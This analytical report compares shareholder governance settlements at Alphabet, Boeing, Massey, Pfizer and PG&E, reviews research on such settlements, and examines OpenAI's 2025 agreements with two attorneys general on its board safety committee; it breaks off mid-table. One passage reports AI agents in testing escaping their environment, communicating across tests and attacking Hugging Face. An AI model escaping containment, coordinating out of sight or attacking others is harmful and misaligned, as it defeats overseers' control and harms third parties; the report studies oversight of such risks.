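Lin concluded, and Feldman agreed, that Alphabet would probably have spent far more than $500 million on compliance over the decade anyway, and that the money was not the main part of the settlement. Patrick Coughlin, who argued for the funds, disputed that Alphabet had merely promised what it would have spent anyway. He said the funds had insisted on a minimum so that Alphabet would put the reforms into effect.

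A guaranteed minimum has some value because it prevents future management from cutting the budget to almost nothing. But a minimum well below current spending would block only very large cuts. To require more spending, the parties would have needed to measure the existing budget and set the minimum above it.

#### Credit for reforms that already existed

Alphabet acknowledged that it had made most of the other changes before it settled. It had started to centralise compliance in about 2022, begun creating the two management committees after the funds sued, and changed its chat policy, and only the board committee did not yet exist.

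Lin doubted that the suit had caused the earlier changes. Google faced investigations and lawsuits from governments on several continents, which gave it much stronger reasons to improve its compliance than a derivative suit that was on hold. She also thought the same pressure would make Alphabet keep the changes, so a promise to keep them was worth less.

The dates don't show whether the suit led Alphabet to create RegReady. Feldman said at the hearing that the funds had sued in December 2020, two years before the program began. He misspoke, because they sued in December 2021 and RegReady began in 2022. The gap is short enough that Alphabet may have planned the program before the suit. But the funds had been demanding records since February 2021, so Alphabet knew by then that a suit was likely.

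Alphabet argued that courts should give credit for reforms that a company adopts while a suit is pending, because otherwise companies will wait until a settlement is final before fixing anything. Feldman called this "the reality of game theory". He said that the next time he tried to settle a case, the other side would approve of his client's reforms but ask the client to delay them.

The argument has some force. If a reform counts in a settlement only when the company has not yet made it, directors have a reason to delay it until the negotiations. In a safety case, people could be hurt during the delay.

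But if everything a company does after being sued earns credit, directors could end the claims against themselves by offering changes that regulators had already forced on the company. Will refused a similar exchange in *Knight v. Miller*.

The incentive to wait is probably also weaker than Feldman suggested, because regulators and prosecutors give companies under investigation credit for early reforms, as the Department of Justice did with Boeing. Alphabet did not wait, although it could not have known whether a judge would count what it did.

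Alphabet cited a 2002 Delaware ruling under which judges presume that a suit caused a benefit that followed it, unless there is evidence that it didn't. A judge could often get better evidence by comparing the shareholders' demand letter with the dates on which the company acted. Feldman recalled that the funds' first letter ran to about 21 single-spaced pages and asked for much more than Alphabet eventually accepted. Shareholders probably deserve some credit if they asked for a specific reform and the company adopted it six months later, but probably not if a regulator had already ordered it.

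#### Warnings ignored and warnings that never arrived

Lin was also concerned that the remedy did not seem to fit the complaint. The funds had alleged that directors repeatedly heard about red flags and ignored them because insiders controlled the board. Yet the main reform was a committee to make sure that directors heard about red flags, which would not help much if they had ignored earlier warnings.

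In their written reply, *Response to June 18 Court Order ECF No. 90 Requesting Supplemental Briefing* (2025), the funds cited Pfizer's committee as a precedent. Coughlin gave a fuller answer at the hearing, where he described two failures. In the first, warnings reached the board, but he saw no sign that anything changed. For instance, board minutes recorded European complaints about Google's exclusive search contracts, and then the fines.

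In the 2025 case, according to Coughlin, the problems were not reaching the board. He said that managers in individual product areas made decisions that looked like good business, and that nobody reviewed them for antitrust risk. Google represented both advertisers and publishers and owned the exchange on which they traded. One executive saw the danger and compared the arrangement to a big bank owning the New York Stock Exchange. Coughlin also said that a deal with Meta divided up part of the advertising market.

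Lin asked whether he meant that some problems had never become red flags because directors had not heard of them. He said yes, which she found helpful. A committee could help warnings reach directors, even if it could not make directors act on them.

The distinction also helps in judging other settlements. A better reporting line might have helped at Boeing, where apparently no one told the directors plainly about the removal-record problem, but not at Massey, where the board could see violations rising.

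Alphabet probably had both problems, and the settlement does little about the first. Larry Page and Sergey Brin, Google's founders, sit on the board and together hold about 53% of the shareholder votes, so other shareholders cannot replace a director if the founders object. Lin acknowledged that the committee did not address insider control directly, but said it was hard to imagine a reform that would.

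#### Why she valued the committee most

Lin gave preliminary approval at the end of the hearing, mainly because of the board committee. Unlike the other reforms, it was clearly both new and a result of the suit. Feldman said the committee was "a hundred percent this lawsuit" and that the two sides had fought over it more than over the money. Coughlin said they had argued about it for a year and a half.

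Both lawyers also told her that no other large technology company had a board committee devoted to regulatory compliance. Coughlin thought that an audit committee naturally concentrates on the accounts and gives compliance whatever time is left. He expected other technology companies to follow Alphabet, just as boards had begun to take audit committees more seriously after the accounting fraud at Enron.

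These are reasonable arguments for having a committee, but Lin heard much less about what management would have to tell it. Nobody discussed how often the "periodic" updates would come or who would decide what went into them. Alphabet's settlement created a more important structure than Boeing's but specified less about the information it would receive.

She did see some value in the management council, because its members would have direct access to the chief executive and could "raise the alarm". Scott+Scott later quoted those words in their motion as if she had been describing the board committee.

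Lin also ordered the parties to post the hearing transcript online with the settlement papers, so shareholders could read that the $500 million was not necessarily new money. Posting the transcript cost almost nothing and gave shareholders a more candid account than a notice written by the two sides.

### Final approval, the fee and enforcement

Lin gave final approval on 30 September 2025. Alphabet had supported approval in *Defendants' Response to Co-Lead Plaintiffs' Motion for Final Approval of Settlement* (2025), but it did not adopt the funds' account of the facts and took no position on the lawyers' fee.

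Scott+Scott had asked for $80 million in fees. In July, Lin had warned that she was reluctant to pay that much to lawyers who would "ride on the coattails" of other people's litigation, and that she would probably base the fee on the work they had done. In September she asked the lawyers to list separately the hours they spent on evidence from other lawsuits and the hours they spent on Alphabet's board records. She awarded $37 million, as Eslinger reported in *Alphabet Judge OKs $500M Investor Deal But Slashes Fee Ask* (2025).

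Cutting the fee did not add to Alphabet's compliance budget, because the fee was separate from the $500 million. The cut may still matter for later cases, because lawyers who expect a judge to look at their hours have less reason to count existing spending as a benefit.

Lin entered the final judgment on 22 October and retained jurisdiction over how Alphabet carries out the settlement, according to Bloomberg Government's *Alphabet Investor Suit Ends After $500 Million Deal for Reforms* (2025). But as with Boeing, the stipulation provides for no outside monitor and no regular reports to the court. Scott+Scott had to return or destroy Alphabet's documents within 60 days of the settlement taking effect, but could keep court filings and its own work that drew on the documents.

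Retained jurisdiction is also less useful for vague promises, which are harder for a judge to enforce. A judge could easily tell whether the management council had met four times in a year, but it would be much harder to show that Alphabet had broken a promise of "periodic updates", since even one update a year might satisfy it.

### What the committee has done since

Alphabet's board adopted the new committee's charter on the day Lin entered judgment. The charter, published as Alphabet's *Risk and Compliance Committee* (2025), fills some of the gaps in the stipulation. The committee must meet at least four times a year and keep minutes. It can investigate any matter brought to its attention, with full access to Alphabet's records, facilities and employees, and can hire its own lawyers and consultants at the company's expense. Managers responsible for risk and compliance may contact it personally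 at any time.

These are strong powers, but the directors have to decide to use them. Management must provide whatever information the committee reasonably requests, which helps only if the directors know what to ask for. Otherwise, the committee receives reports from management "as necessary or appropriate". Alphabet describes these as "regular updates" in its proxy statement, but the charter doesn't require them to be regular.

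#### The same three directors

The committee's three members are Roger Ferguson (chair), Marty Chávez and Robin Washington. The same three people make up the Audit Committee, which Ferguson also chairs, according to Alphabet's *Audit Committee* charter page.

The same people now oversee both the accounts and compliance, which weakens Coughlin's argument for the split. He had told Lin that the old committee paid too little attention to compliance because its members were concerned with the accounts. The stipulation set no rule about membership and, unlike Boeing's, did not require relevant expertise.

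The split may still help because a separate committee has its own agenda, so a discussion of the accounts can't use up all the time for compliance. A former compliance officer makes this point in Bloomberg Law's *Alphabet Is Rethinking Board Risk Oversight. Should You as Well?*, and recalls that a separate risk committee gave directors a clearer view of a wider range of risks. But according to the same article, too many committees can overlap and leave directors with too much to do. Washington sits on three of Alphabet's committees, chairs one of them, and is also a senior executive at the software company Salesforce.

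It is too early to say whether the new committee has made the directors better informed. It met once in 2025 but existed for only about ten weeks of that year, while the Audit Committee met 13 times over the full year. Alphabet will probably report the new committee's 2026 meeting count next spring, and the required progress update is not due until March 2027.

Alphabet has already begun to describe the committee as its own idea. In a letter at the front of the 2026 proxy statement, John Hennessy, the board's chair, says the committee reflects the board's "commitment to robust oversight" and does not mention the lawsuit. Yet the committee is the one reform that both sides attributed to the shareholders, and Alphabet's lawyer had told Lin that the company would not have agreed to it without the lawsuit.

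#### Does the committee oversee AI?

The charter does not mention AI. The funds had raised AI in their case for approval, but mainly as a competition problem, since Google might use its position in search to favour its own AI products. Feldman told Lin that most of the $500 million could be spent complying with AI regulation in Europe.

In 2026 a group of shareholders, led by the pension plan of the United Church of Canada, asked Alphabet to make the Audit Committee formally responsible for AI, including its risks to human rights. They complained that the board had removed an explicit duty to oversee civil and human rights, which dated from 2020, when it rewrote the two committees' charters in October 2025. Neither charter now mentions such a duty. The settlement did not require the board to drop it, so anyone who negotiates a similar split should check that the new charters don't omit any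 existing responsibility.

Alphabet's board opposed the proposal. It replied that the full board regularly discusses AI strategy, and that the Risk and Compliance Committee helps oversee legal, policy, reputational and operational risks, "including those related to AI, as needed". In its view, broad categories let the committees adapt as risks change.

This arrangement has some merit, because AI affects almost everything Alphabet does and it would be worse if most directors left the subject to three colleagues. However, the charter also exempts the committee from responsibility for risks that the full board oversees directly. If AI belongs to the full board, it is unclear which AI risks the committee has to follow. Each group could reasonably assume that the other was looking at the details.

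If Google's researchers found that a new model could help someone carry out a serious cyberattack, the committee would have the power to investigate, and a compliance executive could call its chair that afternoon. But no term in the settlement or the charter specifically requires anyone to tell the committee about such a finding, or sets a deadline for doing so.

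## What the settlements share and what research finds about their effects

Alphabet's new committee is the latest version of a fairly standard remedy. In each of the five settlements below, shareholders won either a new board committee or new duties for an existing one.

| Settlement | Main board term | In place before? | Required duration | Who checks compliance | What happened later |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
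| Massey, 2008 | Quarterly safety reports to the board through a committee | The committee, but not most of its duties | 5 years, though a merger ended it early | The court, on request; outside auditors report to the board | Mine explosion killed 29 in 2010 |
| Pfizer, 2011 | Regulatory and Compliance Committee with its own fund | No | At least 5 years | No outside checker known | Committee still in place in 2024; kickback settlement in 2018 |
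| PG&E, 2017 | Independent committees for safety and nuclear operations | Unclear | Unclear | The court, through the company's reports | Wildfires in 2017 and 2018 |
| Boeing, 2021 | Required safety reports to a committee, and an ombudsperson | The committee, but not the required reports or the ombudsperson | 4 years, or 5 for the ombudsperson | The court, on request | Door plug blowout in 2024 |
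| Alphabet, 2025 | Risk and Compliance Committee | No | 4 years, but the board can change it with notice | The court, on request | Too early to tell |

Massey, PG&E and Boeing each had another serious accident within two years of a judge approving its settlement. The record is discouraging, although the terms may have helped with other problems that nobody outside the companies heard about.

### How well the terms inform a board

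The settlements mainly helped ensure that directors hear something about the main danger. Boeing's terms were the most specific and Alphabet's the vaguest, but even a detailed list of dangers covers only those its drafters thought of.

The settlements focused much less on speed. Massey and Boeing agreed to regular reports, but neither agreed to a deadline for urgent warnings. Regular reports work much better for a hazard that builds up over years, such as coal dust in a badly run mine, than for a sudden mistake. The bolts were missing from Boeing's door plug for less than four months before the accident, so the mistake and the accident could both have fallen between two of the required reports.

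The companies chose different ways to get information to the board without going through management. Massey promised outside auditors, Boeing promised an ombudsperson, and Pfizer promised a committee that could pay its own investigators. These would work better together, because an ombudsperson depends on somebody coming forward, and an auditor can find problems that nobody has reported. The committee would need money to investigate what either of them found.

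The settlements did least to specify when directors must act. The closest any came was Massey's, which required a committee to recommend numerical targets for reducing violations, accidents and near misses. Directors are reluctant to create evidence against themselves, and shareholders' lawyers can easily describe a new committee to a judge but would need engineers to choose a sensible defect rate.

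### What researchers have measured

Roberta Romano published an early study of shareholder suits from the 1970s and 1980s in 1991. *Piling On?* (Choi, Erickson and Pritchard, 2017) summarises her results. Romano found 139 suits against a random sample of 535 public companies, and only 12 of the suits ended with a monetary settlement in a derivative suit. The payments averaged 15 cents a share after lawyers' fees. About 30% of the settlements included governance reforms, most of which she considered cosmetic.

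A later study by Robert Thompson and Randall Thomas, which Choi and his co-authors also summarise, had more mixed results. It covered every derivative suit filed in the Delaware Court of Chancery in 1999 and 2000. Six of the 16 settlements included money. Some settlements brought shareholders clear gains, while others provided nothing specific except lawyers' fees.

Ferris, Jandik and colleagues (2007) reached a more favourable conclusion in *Derivative Lawsuits as a Corporate Governance Mechanism*. They found that the proportion of outside directors on boards rose around the time that shareholders filed derivative suits, and concluded that these suits can be an effective way to improve governance.

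That evidence covers who sits on a board but not what the board knows. Outside directors may be freer to challenge management, but they usually know less about daily operations and depend more on what managers tell them. Massey's independent directors had figures showing that violations were rising, but accepted a reassuring explanation. Ferris and his co-authors also measured changes around the time a suit was filed, so their result doesn't isolate the effect of settlement terms. A company in trouble might have replaced some directors anyway.

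#### What the terms contained

Erickson (2010), in *Corporate Governance in the Courtroom*, looked much more closely at the settlement terms. She read the court records of 182 derivative suits filed in federal courts in the year from July 2005. Public companies settled 42 of these suits. Thirty-five of the settlements included governance terms, and in 17 the company received nothing else.

Erickson then compared the terms with the shareholders' complaints and with what the companies had already told investors about their boards. Many of the terms had little to do with the alleged wrongdoing:

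- Twelve companies agreed to limit how many other boards their directors could sit on, although none of the complaints blamed overcommitted directors.
- Thirteen agreed to let the board or its committees hire advisers. No complaint alleged that the inability to hire them had caused the harm.
- Fourteen adopted attendance policies for directors, but none of the fourteen had a documented attendance problem.

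Other terms required only what companies already did or were legally bound to do. At SFBC International, the shareholders' lawyers listed regular meetings of independent directors without management among the most significant provisions, but the board had adopted that policy before anyone sued. McAfee, a software company, promised to comply with the law on shareholder proposals.

Erickson studied an unusual period, in which 40 of the 182 suits concerned companies that had backdated or repriced stock options. Those settlements usually did address the wrongdoing, but she doubted that they changed much, since prosecutors, regulators and newspapers had already made a repeat very unlikely. She did not track whether the companies' conduct improved afterwards.

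#### More recent evidence

*Parallel Derivative Action Settlement Outcomes* (Bulan, Davis and Hingorani, 2026) covers 164 derivative settlements from 2019 to mid-2026. Each accompanied a securities class action, in which investors claim that a company misled them. Governance terms appeared in 93% of the derivative settlements, but only 24% included money for the company.

Among settlements that included a payment, the median was $9.2 million. Boeing received about 25 times as much, so its case is not typical. Bulan and her co-authors list formal reporting to board committees among the common reforms. But they took their information from the stipulations and did not examine whether companies kept their promises or whether the reforms worked.

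Stulz, Tompkins and colleagues (2021), in *Why Do Bank Boards Have Risk Committees?*, found that setting up a board risk committee did not reduce a bank's risk on average. They don't regard this as a failure, because a bank makes money by taking risks and a good committee helps it choose the right amount. Airline passengers want a safety committee to reduce risk, so the finding is only weak evidence about Boeing or Massey.

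Erickson similarly accepts that independent boards might be better at catching misconduct, even though finance researchers have found no reliable link between board independence and company performance. The studies of derivative suits counted payments, fees, directors and promises. None measured whether warnings reached the board sooner or in a clearer form, which the safety settlements were supposed to achieve.

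### Are governance terms mostly for show?

Critics argue that in a weak case, the directors want the company to release its claims against them, and the shareholders' lawyers want a fee. A court can order the company to pay that fee if the suit gave it a "substantial benefit", and governance reforms can count. Both sides can therefore get what they want if the company makes some inexpensive promises. Romano suspected that many reforms existed to "paper a record to justify an award of attorneys' fees".

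Erickson found that the two sides usually agreed in the stipulation that the company had received a substantial benefit, and that judges rarely questioned this claim. The median fee was $460,000 in settlements with only governance terms, compared with $6.65 million in those where the company received a meaningful amount of money. Bulan and colleagues found a smaller gap in a more recent sample, with medians of $0.8 million and $3.1 million.

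The lower fees suggest that courts value reforms less than cash. But $0.8 million may still be a good return if the lawyers did little work, and some evidence suggests that they do less in these cases. Choi and colleagues studied 264 suits, nearly all of them derivative, that ran alongside securities class actions filed between July 2005 and the end of 2008. Lawyers spent significantly fewer hours on the suits that ended in governance reforms alone. Suits were also more likely to end this way when they involved one of the ten law firms that filed the most suits, particularly if that firm had sued after someone else filed the class action.

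The researchers also looked at 96 cases in which a court dismissed the class action. The companies settled 14 of the parallel suits anyway, but only one of those settlements included money. The companies probably settled these weaker-looking suits to end them cheaply. Still, these findings are correlations, and lawyers might also spend fewer hours on a case because the company agreed to sensible reforms early.

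#### The case for the terms

Public pension funds and other institutional investors reply that they use these suits to improve companies with proven problems. The Boeing and Alphabet settlements partly support this, because the lawyers negotiated Boeing's board reforms separately from the money, and both sides described a long fight over Alphabet's committee.

Defendants could agree at once to a meaningless promise, so hard bargaining over a term is decent evidence that it burdens them, but weaker evidence that it makes anyone safer. Directors might resist a committee because they expect it to expose problems, or because they dislike having outsiders design their board.

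Erickson's criticism that reforms don't fit the wrongdoing doesn't apply well to the main terms at Massey and Boeing, where shareholders complained about safety oversight and won safety reporting. Her point about existing practices fits better, since Boeing and Alphabet both received credit for some things they were already doing. A settlement can contain a valuable reporting line and several terms that add little, so it makes more sense to judge each term separately than to call the whole package real or cosmetic.

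Judges can reject settlements that rely on fillers. In 2008 a federal judge rejected a settlement at Zoran, a chip company, as "illusory" because the company had adopted many of the terms independently of the suit. The two sides renegotiated, and Zoran received a multimillion-dollar payment. The judge's scrutiny clearly helped the company financially, but it did not necessarily improve oversight. If judges want stronger reporting terms, they probably have to ask what information would reach the board, as Judge Lin began to do with Alphabet.

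### What court supervision amounts to

When a judge retains jurisdiction over a settlement, someone with the right to enforce it still has to notice a breach, gather evidence and file a motion. The judge does not normally check on the company by reading the committee's papers each quarter or asking the safety chief whether a report went out on time. Once a motion is filed, the judge can order the company to comply, or hold it in contempt if it has disobeyed a court order.

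The people best placed to file that motion have little reason to look for a breach. The lawyers have received their fee and moved on to other cases, and at Alphabet they had to return or destroy the company's documents. Any benefit from a shareholder's effort would go to the company. The directors know most about whether the reports are arriving, but the settlement is meant to change their own conduct.

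Even when shareholders act, a court may not rule in time, as happened at Massey. PG&E's duty to report to the court was an improvement, because the judge could at least see, without waiting for a complaint, whether a report had arrived.

Federal courts have sometimes been lax even where the rules require them to check. A judge must approve any voluntary dismissal of a derivative suit, and shareholders must receive notice, so that the two sides can't hide a private deal. Erickson found that only two of the 42 voluntary dismissals in her study followed this procedure. If busy judges don't enforce that requirement, they probably won't monitor a safety committee for four years unless someone asks them to.

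### Would an outside monitor do better?

Prosecutors have a stronger tool. Under a deferred prosecution agreement or a guilty plea, they can require a company to pay for an independent monitor, usually a lawyer with a team of specialists. The monitor can interview employees, visit sites, test controls and recommend changes, then report to the government. The company has a strong reason to cooperate, because if it doesn't, prosecutors can revive the charges or ask a judge to punish a breach of probation.

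A monitor therefore solves the problem of discovery by looking for breaches before an accident happens. It is harder to tell whether monitors change companies, partly because their reports usually stay secret. In 2017 a federal appeals court overturned an order to publish a monitor's report on HSBC, a bank that had admitted serious failures in its controls against money laundering. Researchers can count the monitors prosecutors appoint much more easily than they can learn what those monitors found.

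PG&E offers one of the better public records of outside monitoring. After its conviction over the San Bruno explosion, the company spent five years on criminal probation under a monitor and an unusually active judge, William Alsup. Alsup extended the monitor's work to wildfire safety after the Camp Fire. Without anyone having to file a motion, the monitor's inspectors found dangerous trees that PG&E's contractors had missed.

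But when the probation ended in January 2022, Alsup wrote that the attempt to rehabilitate PG&E had failed. He counted at least 31 wildfires that the company had started while on probation, and 113 deaths. The monitor may have prevented other fires, and PG&E could not replace thousands of miles of old equipment in five years. Even so, inspection is not enough if a company can't or won't repair what the inspectors find.

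Boeing had no independent monitor. It reported its own progress to prosecutors, who did not find a breach of its 2021 agreement until after the door plug blowout. In December 2024 another federal judge rejected the plea deal that followed. Zurn quotes his remark that the government had "monitored Boeing for three years" and that it was "not clear what all Boeing has done to breach" the agreement. So even though prosecutors could threaten Boeing with a criminal charge, the judge couldn't tell from what they gave him how the company had fallen short.

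A monitor would probably be more useful than retained jurisdiction alone for terms like those Boeing accepted. The monitor could compare factory records with the committee's papers to see which warnings never reached the committee. Shareholders could bargain for a monitor in a civil settlement too, but the company would have to pay, and neither the directors nor the shareholders' lawyers gain much from the expense.

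### Why nobody can isolate the effect

Most companies that sign these settlements had just suffered a disaster, a scandal or a large penalty, which makes the settlements' effects hard to measure. Comparing these companies with ordinary ones might make the settlements look harmful, because troubled companies tend to have more problems with or without a settlement. If each company is compared with its own past, the settlements could look helpful even if they had no effect, because they tend to follow unusually bad periods and the next few years would often be better anyway.

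A fairer test would compare companies that had similar disasters but differed in whether shareholders won governance terms. Mine explosions and airplane crashes are too rare for this to work well. The shareholders who win terms also tend to have stronger evidence, so even matched companies might differ in how badly their boards had performed.

Government enforcement makes the effects of shareholder settlements harder to isolate. Boeing accepted three sets of obligations in 2021. Its January agreement with prosecutors required controls over manufacturing records, among other things. In May it settled three FAA cases about supplier oversight and agreed to a penalty of about $27 million, which it could reduce to $17 million by taking corrective steps. The shareholders' stipulation followed in November. If the board later heard more about suppliers' defects, any of the three agreements or the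 defects themselves could have been the reason.

This overlap is probably worst for the most serious settlements. In the sample that Bulan and her co-authors studied, about 26% of the settlements that included money accompanied an action by the Securities and Exchange Commission, which regulates American financial markets, compared with 14% of those that didn't. Criminal charges were also more common, at about 8% against 3%. People then tend to credit whichever reform they remember. Even Zurn's 2026 opinion lists Boeing's safety committee, which predates the shareholder settlement, among that settlement's reforms.

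Successful oversight also leaves little public evidence. If a committee hears about a cracked part and stops production for a week, there may be no accident, no lawsuit and no reason to publish the minutes. Outsiders usually see detailed board papers only after something has gone wrong and shareholders have sued, which biases the public record towards failure. This is why outsiders know a lot about Boeing's committee but almost nothing about Pfizer's.

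A more direct measure would be the time between an employee's first serious warning and the first clear mention of it to a director, before and after a settlement. An independent reviewer could calculate this from internal reports and board papers without publishing either. Boeing's record suggests that the result would depend on the kind of warning. Its directors came to hear of accidents much faster, but they could also have learned of those from the news, so the employees' reports about the removal procedure would be a harder test.

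## OpenAI's agreements with two attorneys general, and AI developers' current safety boards

OpenAI offers the closest example of outside authorities setting a board's safety role at an AI developer. In October 2025 the attorneys general of Delaware and California agreed not to oppose OpenAI's planned restructuring. In return, OpenAI made promises about its board's Safety and Security Committee, including its power to stop a model's release. These promises address many of the same issues as Boeing's settlement, though they did not come from an oversight suit. The committee faced a serious test within nine months of the agreements.

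### Why the states had a say

OpenAI began in 2015 as a Delaware nonprofit. Its mission is to ensure that artificial general intelligence (roughly, AI that can match people at most kinds of work) benefits all of humanity. By 2024 it ran a large business through a for-profit subsidiary, which it wanted to turn into a public benefit corporation. The directors of this kind of for-profit company must balance shareholders' financial interests against a stated public purpose and the interests of those the company affects.

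OpenAI originally planned to turn its nonprofit into a separate charity with no explicit connection to AI safety, according to a November 2025 review by Not For Private Gain, a coalition that campaigned over the restructuring.

A nonprofit has no shareholders to object to such a plan. The Delaware Department of Justice's *AG Jennings completes review of OpenAI recapitalization* (2025) explains that the state's attorney general represents the people a nonprofit is meant to benefit, which in OpenAI's case means everyone. Kathy Jennings, the state's attorney general, opened a review in October 2024 and hired outside lawyers and a financial adviser. After pressure from Jennings and California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, OpenAI agreed in 2025 that the nonprofit would control the new company. The two offices then spent months negotiating the details.

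Delaware issued a conditional "Statement of No Objection", and California signed a memorandum of understanding. The Delaware Office of the Governor's *Governor Meyer Issues Statement on Delaware Department of Justice Settlement with OpenAI* (2025) calls Delaware's agreement a settlement, although the state had not sued.

The attorneys general had aims besides safety. The California Department of Justice's *Attorney General Bonta Issues Statement on OpenAI's Recapitalization Plan* (2025) lists OpenAI's commitment to stay in California among the concessions, and the memorandum's first term concerns where OpenAI has its headquarters. Public officials, like shareholders' lawyers, have interests of their own when they bargain, though there is no sign that Bonta gave up a safety term to get this commitment.

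### What OpenAI promised

The California Department of Justice (2025) signed the memorandum on 27 October 2025. Delaware's conditions are similar. The main safety terms are:

- **The committee's place.** The Safety and Security Committee belongs to the nonprofit's board, not the company's. A contract between the two must give it an "effective approval right" over the company's actions on safety and security.
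- **Its power to intervene.** The committee can require safeguards, up to halting the release of a model, even if OpenAI's own risk thresholds would allow the release.
- **Its chair.** The chair sits on the nonprofit's board but not the company's. He may attend all the company's board and committee meetings, and receives the information its directors receive.
- **What directors may weigh.** On safety and security issues, the company's directors may consider only the mission, and not shareholders' financial interests.
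- **Resources.** The company must give the nonprofit the staff, technology and other support it reasonably needs for its mission, free of charge. If they disagree about what is reasonable, the nonprofit's board decides.

None of the five shareholder settlements expressly gave a committee the power to stop a product. Boeing's committee could hear that a factory was struggling, but its settlement did not say it could halt deliveries. On safety questions, OpenAI's directors can't defend a risky release by pointing to the revenue. Directors of a public benefit corporation could normally rely partly on that defence, because they have to balance profit against other interests.

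A lot depends on what counts as a safety question. Choosing how closely to supervise an experimental model affects safety, but a manager might treat it as an ordinary decision about staff and computing costs. OpenAI had not publicly explained how it distinguishes safety questions from ordinary business decisions by September 2026, when Not For Private Gain (2026) reviewed its compliance.

#### Old powers in a new structure

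The committee could already delay releases before the attorneys general intervened. OpenAI's *An update on our safety & security practices* (2024) announced that Zico Kolter, a computer scientist at Carnegie Mellon University, would chair the committee, and that the committee could hold back a model until safety concerns had been addressed. The memorandum describes the power to halt a release as one the committee "has and will continue to have".

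In the Alphabet case, Judge Lin gave little credit for promises to continue existing practice. The attorneys general probably deserve more credit for preserving the committee's powers, because OpenAI had proposed to remove the nonprofit from this role and the committee might otherwise have lost them.

#### How information reaches the committee

The memorandum is weaker on information than on authority. Kolter's right to information depends on what the company tells its own directors, so he won't learn through this term about a problem that managers keep from the company's board.

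Under the 2024 arrangements in OpenAI's own policies, company leaders brief the committee on safety evaluations for major releases, and the committee receives regular reports on technical assessments and on monitoring after release. It also has "regular engagement" with representatives of the safety and security teams, which might let it hear from people closer to the work.

But under the April 2025 version of OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework*, its policy for handling severe risks, senior management accepts or rejects safeguards recommended by an internal group of leaders, and the committee oversees those decisions. OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework*, published in May 2026, is a narrower policy for complying with Californian and European law. Management presents material changes in that policy to the committee "for oversight".

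Unlike the shareholder settlements, the Preparedness Framework sets levels at which the company has to act. If a model reaches the "High" level of a dangerous capability, OpenAI must have adequate safeguards before deploying it. At "Critical", it needs safeguards during development too. These levels are similar to the failure rate at which the pressure-cooker factory should stop shipments. However, the framework left the specific safeguards for critical models to a later update. According to Not For Private Gain, OpenAI had classed a forthcoming model, Astra, as critical for cyberattacks, but by early September 2026 it had still not added those safeguards to the framework. It had paused some training and promised an update.

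The memorandum sets no deadline for telling the committee about an incident and gives employees no right to approach the committee without going through management. Other documents may fill these gaps. A written resolution of September 2024 defines the committee's authority, and the contract between the nonprofit and the company is supposed to set out its approval right. In September 2026, Not For Private Gain was still asking OpenAI to disclose both documents, so outsiders could not tell whether either required prompt warnings.

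### How the committee worked in 2026

When the attorneys general announced the terms, critics doubted that the nonprofit would use its powers. One critic, Weissman, told The Philadelphia Inquirer (2025) that the nonprofit's control was "illusory" because there was no evidence that it had ever imposed its values on the business.

The best evidence that the committee affects OpenAI's products is Kolter's testimony in May 2026, at the trial of Elon Musk's lawsuit against the company and its chief executive, Sam Altman. Kolter said that the committee had twice formally requested a delay to a model, and that its requests for more information had held up other models. He said the company had not pushed back. Most board safety committees have no comparable evidence that their directors affect products rather than just receive reports. But the public doesn't know which models Kolter meant, how long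 the delays lasted or what concerned the committee. The delays may also have happened before the restructuring.

#### The Hugging Face attack

In July 2026 OpenAI disclosed that AI agents it was testing had escaped their test environment and attacked Hugging Face, another AI company. As early as May, some staff had noticed agents from separate tests communicating with each other but had not understood what it meant. Not For Private Gain could not establish whether anyone told the committee about this or about earlier escapes.

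It is not publicly known whether the committee heard about the escapes. If it did and let testing continue, the failure would resemble Massey's. If nobody told it, the failure would be closer to Boeing's with removal records.

The committee's best-known power, to halt a release, is also poorly suited to this kind of accident, because it doesn't affect experimental models that a company is still testing. The committee probably had the authority to step in, since its remit includes model development and it can require other safeguards. But its directors would have needed a warning during the tests, and the briefings OpenAI described in 2024 centred on major releases. OpenAI has said that the committee will oversee its investigation of the attack.

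#### Staff and directors

The committee's members are part-time directors. Not For Private Gain found no public evidence that the nonprofit had any staff dedicated to overseeing the company, though it had hired people to make grants. At the Musk trial, Bret Taylor, who chairs both boards, called the nonprofit a "grantmaking organization" and said the company was the part of OpenAI that ensures safety.

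The memorandum requires the company to provide what the nonprofit reasonably needs, so somebody at the nonprofit must first decide that the committee needs staff. The nonprofit's directors make the final decision, and a committee with no analysts of its own may be the clearest case for using that authority. The *OpenAI Report Card*, an October 2026 website critical of OpenAI, overstates the term when it says the memorandum requires the nonprofit to staff the committee properly.

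Most of those directors also sit on the company's board. Until September 2026, Kolter was the only one who did not. The two directors OpenAI added in July joined both boards. The agreements required a second nonprofit-only director within a year, and on 9 September, about six weeks before the deadline, the nonprofit appointed Paul Christiano, a well-known researcher in AI alignment (the problem of getting AI systems to do what people intend). According to the OpenAI Foundation, as the nonprofit is now called, Christiano also joined the safety committee and became a non-voting observer on the company's board. After his appointment, nine of the nonprofit's 11 directors sat on both boards.

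One advantage of the overlap is that most of the nonprofit's directors hear what the company's directors hear. But it also means they are largely overseeing themselves. The annual training on their separate duties that the memorandum requires seems unlikely to do much to change that.

Christiano strengthens the committee's expertise. He led alignment research at OpenAI from 2017 to 2021 and later worked on testing advanced models for the US government. In *Personal statement on joining the OpenAI board*, Christiano (2026) wrote that the industry, including OpenAI, was not on track to reduce the risk of losing control of AI to an acceptable level. A director who already believes this is less likely to accept a reassuring presentation the way Massey's directors accepted reassuring averages. Christiano added that outsiders should judge AI developers by behaviour and results they can verify.

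By that standard the agreements do fairly badly. Not For Private Gain checked 20 commitments and rated OpenAI "compliant" on only five. It presumed compliance with another eight, often because it had seen no sign of a breach. It found potential noncompliance with three: the rule that directors consider only the mission on safety, the promise of resources, and the requirement that most of the company's directors be independent. The coalition has campaigned against OpenAI's plans, so its ratings are not neutral, but the eight presumptions show how little an outsider can check.

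### Enforcement by a state

The memorandum has no end date, and neither side can terminate it alone. The San Francisco Superior Court has jurisdiction over disputes. OpenAI must also:

- publish a report on its mission at least once a year
- make senior company staff available to the California attorney general's office every quarter, and some of the nonprofit's directors twice a year
- give the office advance notice of material changes to the safety committee's authority
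- give 21 days' notice before the nonprofit consents to certain changes, such as a change of control of the company.

Members of the nonprofit's Mission and Strategy Committee attend the twice-yearly meetings. The memorandum doesn't require anyone from the safety committee to attend, which seems a missed opportunity. It also doesn't appoint a safety monitor. California can hire experts at the nonprofit's expense, but only to review the transactions and changes that require 21 days' notice.

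The nonprofit's control also depends on a special class of shares that its board can give up. California would get notice of a change of control, but the memorandum gives the state no express right to block one.

The table compares these terms with Boeing's settlement, the most specific of the shareholder agreements.

| | Boeing, 2021 | OpenAI, 2025 |
|---|---|---|
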